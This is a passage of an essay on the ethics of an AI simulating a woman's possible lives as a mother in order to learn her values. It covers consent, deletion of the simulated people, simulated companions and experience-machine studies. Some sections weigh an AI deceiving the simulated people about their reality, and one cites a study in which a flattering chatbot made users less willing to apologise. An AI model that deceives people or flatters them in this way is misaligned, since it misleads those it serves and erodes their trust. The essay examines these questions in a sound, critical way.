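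Suffering is the hardest to avoid, because the experience itself may contain it. An AI that simulates a soldier's later values in full detail has to simulate the war, and the same applies to grief and addiction. Even motherhood can involve terrible suffering. If 1% of the simulated children died, about ten in a thousand simulated mothers would lose a child. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that limited harm to a simulated character might be justified if it would be permissible to treat a human the same way in similar circumstances. By that standard, the AI could perhaps give the simulated Ana some bad nights, but it could not kill her child to see how her priorities change.

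Parents also create people who will suffer. Bradley and Saad answer that parents usually intend to love and look after a child for its own sake, whereas the company creates Emma because she is useful, and can foresee that she will be harmed mostly for other people's benefit. The simulated Ana is in much the same position as Emma, since she exists to help someone else make a decision and receives nothing for it.

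The AI would also deceive her about almost everything. She would believe that her home and her child were real and that nobody was recording her thoughts. Banks (2012) said in *The Hydrogen Sonata Forum* that he was fascinated by simulations like this, whose inhabitants do not know a fundamental truth about their world. Bradley and Saad point out that one can object to deception on this scale without thinking lying is always wrong. Telling her the truth would remove the objection, but it might change what the AI learns. She also could not leave, and although she could vote in simulated elections, she would have no say in how the AI treated her.

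Once the AI has read off the simulated Ana's values at 40, it no longer needs her. Yudkowsky calls stopping and erasing a conscious program murder. A reader of his 2008 essay asked why it would be cruel to delete someone painlessly if she would never have existed otherwise. Another reader replied that, by the same logic, parents could painlessly kill their children. This is a good reply because Ana, at 40, has plans and a child she loves, and she expects to turn 41. These things matter to her just as much even though an AI created her for a purpose.

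Some of the harm might happen before the AI had a useful model. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma spends the equivalent of about a million years in states like dreaming or psychosis while engineers correct her. An AI that built an emulation of Ana by trial and error might likewise create many confused or frightened versions of her before one worked. Bradley and Saad add that such minds might suffer in ways humans cannot, so developers might not know what harm to look for.

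### How many people might there be?

Suppose the AI plans 1,000 runs and thinks there is a 1% chance that such runs are persons. The expected number of persons is then 1,000 × 0.01, or 10.

The runs share one program, so either all of them are persons or none are. There is a 99% chance that the AI creates nobody and a 1% chance that it creates 1,000 people. The expected number, ten, is misleading if it suggests that the AI would probably create about ten people. That would be true if each run had a separate 1% chance of being a person, in which case the chance of creating nobody would be only 0.004% (0.99^1000).

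Cutting the number of runs from 1,000 to 100 would lower the expected number of persons from ten to one, but it would leave a 1% chance of creating people. It would also widen the margin of sampling error from about three percentage points to about ten. Research into what makes a simulation a person could help more, because its findings would apply to every run. If they lowered the credence that the simulations are persons from 1% to 0.01%, the expected number of persons in 1,000 runs would fall to 0.1.

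The same service for eight billion people would take eight trillion runs. At the same credence, there would be a 1% chance of creating a thousand simulated persons for every person alive, not counting any simulated partners and children who were also persons. The expected number of simulated persons, without those partners and children, would be 80 billion.

Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the chance that a whole brain emulation has interests comparable to a human's below 1%. They consider it reasonable to put the chance that it is conscious and has some moral interests at 50% or more. They note that people accept far less than a 1% risk of serious harm from airlines or drinks companies, so even that chance is too high to ignore. The estimate should be far lower for a small statistical formula, so the case against running a simulation is strongest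 for the most detailed ones.

### Could Ana consent for her copies?

Ana might say that she consents, since the copies are copies of her. Her consent would count for more than Emma's, because each simulated Ana starts with the real Ana's memories, including the memory of saying yes. Emma cannot consent to the process that creates her, because she does not exist until it has begun.

After the copying, however, 1,001 women remember agreeing, and only one of them will receive the answer. Bradley and Saad think consent needs stronger evidence when a treatment mainly benefits someone else, as when a person donates a kidney to a stranger. Each simulated Ana would be giving up much more than a kidney. She might also work out from the numbers that she was probably simulated, so keeping her deceived might require erasing her memory of consenting.

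The consent would also have to last. The simulated Ana cannot withdraw, as a volunteer in a medical study can, because she does not know she is in a study. Bradley and Saad warn that someone whose psychology changes drastically may not go on consenting. In Ana's case, that change is the reason for the run. At 32, she might not mind a copy ending at 40, but by then the copy has a seven-year-old and may mind very much. If Paul is right about transformative experience, Ana also cannot fully understand what she is agreeing to.

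Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* calls it an open question whether an emulation may volunteer for painful or even lethal experiments if a backup will replace it. Current views on self-experimentation rule this out, although Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap on brain emulation, notes that ideas about acceptable suffering and risk have changed before. Bostrom and Shulman think an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without consenting. But they do not think consent is always enough, partly because someone could make and exploit an enormous number of copies of one unusually obliging individual.

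Consent works best for short, mild runs. A copy who agreed in the morning to spend a simulated afternoon babysitting would have changed little by evening, though someone would still have to decide what happened to her afterward.

### Treating the simulated people better

The AI could simulate only good experiences, but this would bias its answer. Suppose 20% of Ana's possible lives as a mother go badly, and she would make the same choice again in 10% of those and 75% of the others. She would then make the same choice in 62% of all her possible lives, but an AI that simulated only the good ones would report 75%. The AI also cannot always know in advance which lives will be good, and stopping a run when things go wrong would raise the problem of deletion again. Bostrom and Shulman recommend designing digital minds and their surroundings so that the minds spend nearly all their time above the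 point where life is neither good nor bad. They would avoid creating a mind that was likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

Another idea is to give the simulated Ana a long period of happiness to compensate for a bad one. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that having supported a colleague's pay raise doesn't justify stealing $1,000 from her. And one simulated Ana's happiness cannot make up for what the AI did to another. Bradley and Saad also expect commercial pressure to work against such compensation, just as many shoppers buy cheaper meat even though the animals had worse lives.

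The AI could store the final state of each run instead of deleting it. Bostrom and Shulman propose preserving the final states of the most advanced AI systems so that people could revive them later and give them better lives. They suggest that spending about 0.1% of a system's running budget on this might be reasonable. If storing every final state costs too much, they would keep enough information to recreate each one exactly. For Ana's AI, that could mean keeping the starting model, the details of the simulated world and the random seed, which might take little space because every run shares the same model. But recreating a final state this way would mean running all eight years again. Bostrom and Shulman count a repeated run as further experience, so the simulated person would go through any grief a second time.

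Storing the final state itself avoids this, but it takes more space. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation at the level of single neurons needs 8,000 terabytes, so 1,000 of them would need eight million terabytes before any compression. Bradley and Saad also ask when to make a backup, and what would guarantee that nobody eventually destroyed it. A stored person whom nobody ever revives is not much better off than a deleted one, but storage is still better than deletion because it gives later generations the chance to correct the mistake.

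Letting the simulated people continue would be a fuller remedy. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested moving them into a permanent simulation, which would also discourage an AI from creating them casually, because it would have to reserve computing power for each one. Another suggested letting each of them live out a full, normal life at high speed. If the simulated Anas lived to 85 instead of stopping at 40, each run would cover 53 years instead of eight and need more than six times as much computing power. By then her child would be an adult, perhaps with children. If these descendants were also persons, the AI would never be able to stop without ending someone's life. Continuing would not help a simulated Ana whose life was miserable unless the AI changed her circumstances.

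The simulated people might also have a claim to more than survival. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes a version of CEV that includes the wishes of every sentient being and adds new beings as they come into existence. This would give simulated people some protection, because almost all of them would object to intense suffering. But the AI would then have to extrapolate their wishes too. If it took 1,000 runs to learn one person's values, learning those of 1,000 simulated Anas would take another million runs, and each of those might create another person whose wishes counted. To avoid this, the AI would need a way to learn their values without detailed simulation, and it could then use the same method for the real Ana.

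Another suggestion is to merge memories so that something of each simulated person survives. One of Yudkowsky's readers proposed that the AI add the minds it creates to its own instead of destroying them. But keeping someone's memories may not preserve the person. When another reader argued that scanning digital people could preserve anything of real value in them, someone asked him to imagine an AI that kept his knowledge of Scandinavian baseball scores and erased the rest of him. An AI that records only whether the simulated Ana still wants the promotion does something similar. If it ever became possible, the AI could instead give the simulated Ana's memories to the real Ana, but 1,000 runs would contain 8,000 years of them. Ana would remember raising children who had never existed in her own life, and grieving for some of them. She had asked for advice about motherhood, but these memories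 would change her more than most experiences of motherhood could.

### Could the stakes justify the cost?

Some people would accept all these wrongs for a large enough benefit. If simulating people were the only way to give a very powerful AI the right goals, refusing might put everyone's future at risk. Yudkowsky anticipated this argument in 2008. He granted that the future might outweigh even the deaths of a few trillion simulated people, but insisted that killing them would still be an enormous wrong. In his view, anyone who would hesitate to kill a million people with a nuclear weapon should hesitate here too.

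His reply leaves open that the harm could sometimes be justified, but it means that anyone who wants to cause it must show that the benefit is large enough and that no less harmful method would work. Bradley and Saad are more skeptical. They note that people have often justified atrocities against outsiders by the benefit to their own group. A company might also argue that it must mistreat emulations now because a less ethical competitor would otherwise get there first, but if every company reasoned this way, they would create the race they all feared.

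The argument from high stakes is much weaker for Ana. With 1,000 runs of eight years each and a 1% credence that the simulated people are persons, the expected harm is 80 years of a person's life spent under deception, plus ten deaths if the AI deletes the runs. Ana gets a better estimate of whether she would still want a promotion, but she could learn part of this from simple models and from other mothers, with almost no risk of creating a person. Unless new evidence brings the credence far below 1%, the AI should not run such a detailed simulation to help with an ordinary life decision.

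Waiting for that evidence also keeps more options open. In *Can't Unbirth a Child*, Yudkowsky recommends that anyone with too much power do only what they must and avoid what they cannot undo. An AI that waits can still run the simulation later, but it cannot undo creating a thousand people. But if the AI waits, Ana may have to decide before anyone knows whether the simulation would be a person.

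## Who are the other people in a simulated life?

Many experiences that change people's values depend on other people. Ana cannot become a mother without a child, soldiers form their loyalties among comrades, and converts usually join a congregation. In the procedure's notation, these other people are part of the world, *W*, along with the job market and the cost of childcare. But Ana's partner is harder to simulate than a job market. He answers her, remembers what she said last week and changes because of her, so he needs something like an *M* of his own.

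Simulating the other people in Ana's life is a separate problem from simulating Ana. Even a perfect model of her would end up with the wrong values if it spent eight years with an inaccurate model of her partner. The errors also compound. If the simulated partner is slightly too patient, Ana quarrels with him less, which gives him less to be impatient about.

### People she knows and people she will meet

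The AI can model Ana's partner, mother and boss from data, but they may not have agreed to provide any. Ana can hand over her messages, but other people wrote half of them. She will probably also tell the AI a lot about these people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had about 2,000 British adults talk with an AI every weekday for four weeks. Participants scored an average of 68 out of 100 for comfort in sharing personal information with it.

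Ana's partner could consent to being simulated, but he might regret it. If he leaves her in 300 of 1,000 runs, her result includes a prediction about him that he never asked for. If he refuses consent, the AI could simulate him using only Ana's descriptions. The simulated Ana would then have a child with a man based on her beliefs about him, and she wouldn't discover how the real man might differ as a father from what she expects.

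The AI has to draw people Ana has not met, such as other parents at the playground or a second partner, from a population. It cannot draw them at random, because Ana chooses her friends and they choose her. The people it draws also need to be varied enough. When language models played invented people going through life events, the characters' personalities changed much more uniformly than real people's. If Ana's AI used such characters, she might never meet the eccentric friend who would have changed her mind about her career.

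### The child who does not exist

The AI has no data about Ana's child, who doesn't exist yet. It could start from the parents' genes, but each parent passes on one chromosome from each of 23 pairs, which allows 2^46 combinations, or about 70 trillion, even before counting the pieces that paired chromosomes exchange. The AI can pick one combination, estimate a temperament from it and let the simulated child grow up, but the real child will almost certainly be a different person.

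That may not matter for sleep, money or time, since most babies disrupt all three, but it matters more for love. If the child in one run is a boy called Leo, the simulated Ana at 40 values Leo in particular and would not exchange him for a healthier or cleverer boy. To use this result, the AI has to translate "she would give up the promotion for Leo" into "she would give up the promotion for whichever child she has". This is reasonable if most of the simulated Anas would do the same for very different children. If only those with a sick child would, the AI has learned how Ana responds to a child's illness rather than to motherhood in general.

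Attachment to one child also distorts answers to some questions more than others. A mother asked whether she would make the same choice again may think she is being asked whether Leo should exist. The AI could get a more useful answer by asking whether she wants the promotion, or what she would advise a younger friend to do.

People can become attached to a particular individual even when it is software. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for most ChatGPT users, and some of them protested until the company restored GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts and found that about 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Such feelings are more common in protesters' public posts than among users overall, but the posts show that a better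 replacement does not always satisfy people.

### How simple can a convincing companion be?

The AI could simulate each companion in as much detail as Ana, or only well enough to convince her. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, calls people simulated in the second way "shadow-people". He also suggests that a simulation could fill in microscopic objects only when someone looks at them. Ana's AI could similarly wait until she is in the room to work out what her colleagues say. But Bostrom says it is unclear how much less computation shadow-people would need, and that it may be impossible for something to behave exactly like a human without being conscious.

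The best-known early attempt at simple companions is Smallville, a simulated town from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). Each of its 25 characters started from a one-paragraph description, and a language model generated their actions. The program stored each character's experiences as text, retrieved those that were recent, important or relevant, and periodically used them to produce broader conclusions. The researchers told one character that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party, and within two simulated days 12 others had heard about it.

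The researchers then interviewed the characters, and 100 people ranked the answers by how believable they were. The full system beat versions with less access to memories, plans and conclusions. It also beat crowdworkers who answered in character, though the researchers meant them only as a basic standard. The characters still made odd mistakes. One said that her neighbor, Adam Smith, had written *Wealth of Nations*, because the language model had been trained on text about the 18th-century economist with the same name. Later systems such as LifeMem use years of dated events from real people's lives, which should make characters more consistent. But someone who lives with a character for eight years has far more chances to notice that something is wrong than the judges in Smallville, who were only watching.

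More recent studies have looked at people who take part in the relationship themselves, and many become attached to a partner that offers very little. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 students exchange answers to questions with an unseen partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers were written beforehand, either by real students or by PaLM 2, an old Google model that had invented six characters from a one-sentence prompt. No partner could therefore respond to anything a participant said. When the questions were personal and participants believed they were talking to a human, they felt closer to the AI characters than to the real students (4.5 versus 3.9 on a nine-point scale). The AI characters had revealed more about themselves. Telling participants that the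 partner was an AI reduced closeness but did not prevent it.

Kirk and colleagues studied attachment for longer, over a month of five-to-ten-minute conversations. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it act more or less eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned participants to different versions. The eager versions made people about six points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. Moderately eager versions produced the most attachment. People clearly noticed when the AI remembered earlier conversations, but this made little difference to most outcomes. At the end of the month, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye.

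People who already use companion apps can form a much stronger bond. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 101 users of the app Replika. On average, these users felt closer to their chatbot than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. In a second survey, 120 users expected to mourn the chatbot more than a favorite app or car, but less than a pet. The researchers recruited both groups from online communities of Replika fans, so the respondents were probably among the app's most devoted users.

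Together, the studies suggest that it would be fairly easy to make a simulated Ana feel something for a companion, but none of them shows that a simple companion could replace a child or a spouse for years.

### Would a simple companion teach the same values?

A simple model of a companion might be enough because other people can affect Ana only through what they do. If a simple model of her child cried, laughed and clung to her exactly as a detailed one would, her brain would receive the same signals and her values would change in the same way. A newborn also does few things, so the first months might need only a simple model, perhaps a more elaborate version of the infant simulators that some schools give to teenagers.

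Studies of chatbots give some reason to doubt this, because people can grow more attached to a chatbot without feeling closer to it or benefiting from it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants became sadder each week about conversations ending, while feeling less connected and understood. About 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less. A month of conversations with the more eager versions had no measurable benefit for emotional or social health. If Ana's simulated child produced this kind of attachment, the AI might report that she would give up her career for him when it had measured something closer to a habit.

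Other studies have looked for effects on people's relationships with other humans. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. They found no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. These users were not randomly assigned to the app, so something else in their lives may explain part of the result. The shorter study required only ten minutes a day, far less time than raising a child takes, so we can learn little about Ana from its lack of an effect.

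Research on flattery provides the clearest evidence that a companion's behavior can affect what people are willing to do for others. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either tended to take their side or did not. People who talked with the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. They also trusted the AI more and thought its answers were better. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 participants.

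Designers could make Ana's companions convincing without her learning much from them. A partner who always agrees with her might seem very believable, but living with him would not teach her to compromise. A child who never wanted anything inconvenient would teach her even less about motherhood.

However, both versions in the experiment were language models that differed in behavior, not in level of detail. A programmer can make a simple companion stubborn, ill or unfair, but it is hard to know how stubborn Ana's own child would be, at what age and about what. Typical behavior may be good enough for questions that depend on broad demands, such as whether she would have the energy for a more senior job. A simple companion is much less likely to lead to the right answer when the question depends on a long history with one person, such as whether she would forgive her partner for an affair.

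### How the numbers grow

Suppose the AI decides that five other people need as much detail as Ana: her child, partner, mother, boss and closest friend. Each run then contains six detailed minds, and 1,000 runs contain 6,000. If there is a 1% chance that minds of this kind are persons, the expected number of persons rises from 10, for Ana alone, to 60. The AI would owe these people whatever it owes the simulated Ana. The real Ana could at least consent before the AI copied her, but her child could not.

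The five companions have lives of their own. Her boss has a family, and her friend has a job. If each of the five needed another five people simulated in detail, and none of them overlapped, a run would contain 31 minds and the whole set of runs would contain 31,000. At some point the AI has to use simple characters instead. If it simulated only her partner and child in detail, the total would be 3,000.

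The AI could test which companions need to be simulated in detail by adding detail to one at a time and seeing whether the simulated Ana's answers change, as it would with the hormones of pregnancy. The child is the hardest to test this way, because the AI may have to create a detailed child to find out whether one would change her answers.

### Growing up together

Other people are also central to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which asks what humanity would want if people "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include social life partly for accuracy, since people will influence one another. He also wanted it to capture the "social forces contributing to niceness", meaning the ways living with others makes people better, so CEV may leave out influences such as trash-talk television. Ana's AI has less freedom to leave things out, and its simulation should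 include such television if her partner watches it every evening.

In Ana's runs, the companions are extra minds that exist only to influence her. CEV extrapolates everyone together, and the AI is also trying to learn her partner's and mother's wishes, so one joint extrapolation can serve all of them. But an error about one person can spread to everyone that person knows.

Yudkowsky admitted that social life is probably too complex to predict in detail, though he thought a single mind was just as hard. Social life does seem hard to predict. Even in Smallville, Park and colleagues chose not to rerun the town for each version of their system, because the runs would have diverged and been hard to compare. But predicting several people may be harder than predicting one. If the AI had a 90% chance of correctly predicting whatever matters about each of Ana's five companions, and the errors were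 independent, it would be right about all five only 59% of the time. On the other hand, Ana's life with other people could be easier to predict than her life alone, because people steady one another. For example, a friend may talk her out of resigning after a bad week.

When the future depends on decisions people have not made yet, CEV is supposed to leave options open and wait for those decisions. But if most of the uncertainty about Ana's career comes from whether her partner would cut his own working hours, she can do better by asking him.

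## Must the simulated person believe that the experience is real?

How the simulated Ana responds to the people around her also depends on what she thinks they are. If she knows that her son Leo is part of a simulation, she may not change the way a real mother would. She might enjoy his company but refuse to give up a promotion for him, or give it up easily because she thinks the job is no more real than he is. If she doesn't know, she may change as the real Ana would, but only because the AI has deceived her, and much of what she feels about Leo would rest on a false belief.

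The false belief doesn't necessarily make the AI's answer less accurate. When people mistake a fire drill for a real fire, their behavior is good evidence of what they would do in a real one. Similarly, the simulated Ana is wrong about Leo, but the AI is trying to learn what the real Ana would value if she had a child, and she would be right about that child. Deceiving the simulated Ana may be a serious wrong if she is a person, but it does not make her a worse guide to the real Ana, whereas telling her the truth might.

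### Can the AI ask without revealing the simulation?

Christiano's 2012 proposal has this problem because the simulated person would soon realize that their situation was hypothetical. Christiano said that discovering this would change his views about how much people in hypothetical situations matter morally. The simulated person is there to answer moral questions, so the setting could change their answers.

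The 2021 version tries to avoid this by relying on people whose lives look like real ones. Ideally, none of them would have reason to think they were helping to define the AI's goal. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had also criticized the 2012 version, pointed out that the last person in the chain is busy with her own life and is not thinking about what someone long ago should do. To get her opinion, the AI could copy her, put the copy in a virtual environment, describe the earlier person's situation and ask. But the copy would know she was not in the real world.

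Christiano answered that the AI should ask people only what they want for their own futures. Suppose that in one possible future, Ana wants to build a hospital, but the AI cannot help because it gathered too few resources decades earlier. The AI counts this against that whole course of events and considers a different one. Ana has only said what she wants and does not know that the AI counted her answer against her own past.

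Christiano doubted that this could fully work, because people who guess what effect their answers have may hide their regrets to protect their own existence. They might also look for signs that a possible future is their own and rate it above the others. An AI that expected approval whatever it did would have no reason to prepare well for them. He said it was unclear how to handle this.

Ana's AI has an easier task, because a job offer or a younger friend's request for advice would not make the simulated Ana suspicious. Dai's difficulty still applies when the AI wants her opinion on the real Ana's exact circumstances, such as whether to wait two years until her savings recover. A friend who asked for advice and had the same savings, job and partner as her would seem very strange.

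### People react to things they know are not real

The AI would not need to deceive the simulated Ana if the experience would change her in the same way when she knew it wasn't real. Nobody can test this yet. The closest evidence comes from virtual reality, where people often react as if what they see were real, even though they know it isn't.

Researchers call this experience "presence". In 2009 Mel Slater, who studies virtual reality, divided it into two illusions. The place illusion is the feeling of being in the place the equipment displays, and the plausibility illusion is the feeling that the events there are really happening. People can have both while knowing for certain that they are illusions. *A Separate Reality*, a 2022 review that updates Slater's account, gives the example that most people would jump back if a virtual cube fell toward their toes.

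The place illusion depends mainly on the view changing correctly as people move, and it tends to return after an interruption. Plausibility is more fragile. In one study, participants saw a fight about soccer in a virtual bar, and some objected that soccer fans would never drink in a bar with that decor. Yet people in treatment for a fear of heights accepted a whale swimming between buildings without comment. *A Separate Reality* argues that plausibility does not return once people have lost it, but acknowledges that there is little evidence yet. Everything the simulated Ana sensed would come from the simulation, so she would have little reason to doubt where she was. But she knows her own life well, and a small mistake, such as her mother forgetting a story she has told for years, might make her doubt everything else.

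Some of the strongest reactions come from a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. In the 1960s, Milgram had volunteers give a man a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The volunteers did not know that the man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 65% continued to the highest setting despite his protests. Such experiments eventually ended because people objected to deceiving and distressing volunteers.

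*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) repeated Milgram's procedure without the deception. The learner was an obviously computer-generated woman. Of the 34 participants, 23 could see and hear her, while the other 11 met her briefly and then received her answers only as text. Everyone in the text group gave all 20 shocks. Six of the 23 who could see her stopped early, and 12 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one in the text group. Five of those 12 knew Milgram's work well, which may have influenced them.

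The average heart rate of those who could see her rose from 70 beats per minute at rest to 78 near the end, while the text group's rose at first and then fell almost to its resting level. When she stopped answering, those who could see her knew that waiting could not help anyone, but they waited a median of 23 seconds, compared with seven in the text group, before declaring her silence a wrong answer. Eight of them read the question out again.

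Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, found a subtler sign of concern among 40 male students. The students read a virtual learner the possible answers, with the correct one printed in capitals. A control group of 20 read the same words with no learner present. The students who had to give shocks emphasized the correct answer about two to three decibels more than the controls did, apparently to help the learner avoid a shock.

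Slater and colleagues suggest that participants knew explicitly that they were hurting nobody, but that everything they saw and heard gave them implicit knowledge that they were causing distress. Similarly, a simulated Ana who knew the truth about Leo might still hurry to him when he cried and hate leaving him.

Knowing that the learner was not real still made a difference. Some participants in 2006 said they could continue only by reminding themselves that nothing was really happening. In the 2018 experiment, 34 of the 40 students continued to the end, a higher share than in Milgram's best-known version. The comparison is rough, because the 2018 experimenters put less pressure on people to continue but made it clear that the learner was virtual.

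### A reaction is not yet a value

Someone can cry at a film and leave the cinema with the same priorities as before. The shock sessions in 2006 lasted about ten minutes, and afterward the virtual woman reappeared and said that she was fine. Motherhood changes what people care about over years, partly through sacrifices that they cannot take back, and participants in the experiments made no such sacrifices. *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality* comes a little closer to showing a change in values, because people who had experienced harassment from the victim's perspective conformed less in a later virtual Milgram scenario. But they changed their behavior in another simulation, which does not show that they had come to value anything new.

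Knowing that an experience is simulated may also change how people react to it. *I Know It Is Not Real (And That Matters)* (2022) proposes that people in virtual reality feel present while believing that "this is not really happening." The belief may leave the feeling intact but change its effects. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which everyone saw the same moving face, but people who thought it was a picture on a screen reacted less strongly to its gaze than people who thought someone was looking at them through a window. In another study, real food made people salivate but virtual food did not, perhaps partly because virtual food has no smell.

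In a third study, people stood on a virtual plank at a great height. Those who stayed more aware that it was virtual felt less fear, enjoyed the fear more and were more likely to jump off. The researchers measured this awareness but did not manipulate it, so bolder people may have found it easier to remember that the plank was virtual.

The plank result is the most worrying one for Ana's AI. If knowing that the experience isn't real only made every reaction a third weaker, the AI could correct for it. But no simple correction will work if that knowledge can turn fear into enjoyment and caution into daring. A simulated Ana who had it might find a night in the emergency room with Leo exciting, or resign from her job just to see what happened.

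Some researchers think virtual and real experience are more alike than this suggests. *Presence Is Reality* (2026) challenges the usual division between feeling present in a virtual place and having a sense of reality. *The Reality Illusion*, which presents that paper to general readers, argues that people perceive simulated environments exactly as they perceive the real world. This may be true of perception, but a simulated Ana could see Leo just as a mother sees her son and still believe nothing real depended on how she treated him.

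Telling her the truth also might not spare her much suffering. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a research review, quotes a critic who described the 2006 experiment as "capable of traumatizing its subject despite its virtual nature." A simulation becomes harder to run without wronging people as its effects on them get closer to those of reality. Slater and colleagues recognized that the ethical objection to Milgram's work would return if virtual reality became so good that participants could not tell it from the real world.

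### Do people care whether their lives are real?

If people cared only about how their lives felt, the simulated Ana could learn the truth and value Leo as before. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people care about more than this. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted. In the 1989 version, you would enter it for life and forget having done so, so you would believe you were really writing a great poem or loving someone who loved you back. In *The Experience Machine*, the original text from 1974, one of Nozick's reasons for refusing is that we want to do certain things, "and not just have the experience of doing them."

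Most people who hear the original story refuse the machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, found that 66 of 79 students (84%) preferred reality. But they may have been attached to the lives they already had, whether or not those lives were real. To test this, Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, only three of 24 wanted to leave. More tellingly, students whose real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco found reality about as attractive as did students who knew nothing about their real lives. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that a preference for the status quo and a dislike of risk may explain why people refuse the machine.

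Other versions of the story also weaken the case that people value contact with reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that Weijers asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine, and a slight majority, 55%, chose the machine. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill, and acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. The pill improves how people feel without cutting them off from the world around them, so the result fits Nozick's idea that contact with reality matters. But a pill is also more familiar than a machine that takes over a person's life, which could also explain the difference.

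Later experiments suggest that people are especially reluctant to lose the real people in their lives. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) asked 140 Americans whether entering a machine permanently would be best for them, leaving aside the effects on anyone else. The machine would give them enhanced, simulated versions of the people they loved, and 42% said they should enter. In a separate group of 101, who were told that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and could no longer be reached, 68% said they should enter. About a third still preferred reality, though some of them may have been thinking of their homes or the new people they could meet.

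Contact with reality therefore seems to matter in itself to some people, and relationships with real people seem to matter to many more. If Ana is like them, a simulated Ana who learned the truth about Leo would probably value her life with him differently. The experiments cannot show how much she would change, because the participants were choosing whether to enter a machine and had not spent eight years loving someone inside one.

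David Chalmers would object to calling Leo unreal. He argues that virtual objects really exist as digital objects made of data in a computer, and can affect one another and the people who interact with them. *A Separate Reality* says of its virtual cube that "there is no cube there," but on Chalmers's view a virtual cube does exist, and so does Leo.

But when the simulated Ana thinks of her son, she means someone who can be happy or frightened and who loves her. If the AI simulates Leo in as much detail as it simulates her, he may be such a person, and her belief that she has a son who needs her is close to the truth. If he is a simple program that imitates a child, he is still a real digital object, but she is badly mistaken about him. The AI can therefore deceive her less by simulating him in more detail, at the risk of creating another person.

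### Ways around the choice

The problem is easiest to avoid when the simulated Ana is not a person. A simple psychological model can include an entry for whether she believes her child is real, and the AI can set it to "yes" without deceiving anyone. The other solutions are for simulations that might be people.

The AI could erase Ana's knowledge of the simulation while it runs, as Nozick's machine does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bramble feared that the machine might replace your consciousness with a different one, which would amount to killing you. Belshaw thought that it would have to alter your mind heavily, since an ordinary person who found herself rivaling Proust as a novelist would think it odd. Having a baby would not seem odd to Ana, so the AI might need to remove only her memories of discussing the simulation.

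The AI could even avoid erasing any memories by starting from a record of Ana made before she heard of the idea, though that version of her would never have consented. Both approaches would work less well if such services became common, because everyone would then know that they might be living in a simulation. Both also deceive Ana, because the AI has arranged for her not to know that she is in one.

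A compromise would be to hide only some of the facts. In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) restaged Milgram's experiment with 14 professional actors, who developed characters with a director and then entered the situation without some of the background information. The simulated Ana could likewise know that she was in a simulation but not what would happen to her. This might make her reactions more spontaneous, but she could still treat motherhood as a part to play, and the AI would then learn what her character valued rather than what Ana herself valued.

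The AI could also give the real Ana the same doubt as her copies by truthfully telling all of them that they might be in a simulation. If there were only one copy, each might reasonably think that she had a 50% chance of being the real Ana. With 1,000 copies, the chance would be about 0.1%. The AI's prediction would be more accurate because the copies would be in the same position as the real Ana, and the AI wouldn't have to lie to anyone. But the real Ana would have to raise her child while thinking that he was almost certainly simulated, which would spoil the experience the AI was meant to predict.

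The AI could also record the simulated Ana's values at 40 and tell her the truth afterward, so that knowing it could not affect her answer. If the AI then asked her again and she still put Leo before the promotion, her love for him would not depend on his existing outside a computer. But the real Ana does not need to know this, since her own child will be real. The only good reason to tell the simulated Ana is that she may have a right to know. Telling her would end the deception, but she would still have been deceived, and the truth might take away much of what made her life good. The AI could ask the real Ana in advance whether she would want to be told, but after eight years with Leo, the simulated Ana might give a different answer.

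## What if different simulated lives lead to different values?

After eight years with Leo, the simulated Ana may disagree with the real Ana about many things. She may also disagree with simulated Anas who never had a child. Errors in the model can cause such disagreements, but even a perfect simulation would produce them if Ana's later values depend on what happens to her. Her AI would then have many accurate answers about what she would come to value, and it would have to decide what to do with them.

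### Spread, muddle and distance

In his proposal for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far an AI can rely on an extrapolated wish. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them, but they help sort out the disagreements among the simulated Anas.

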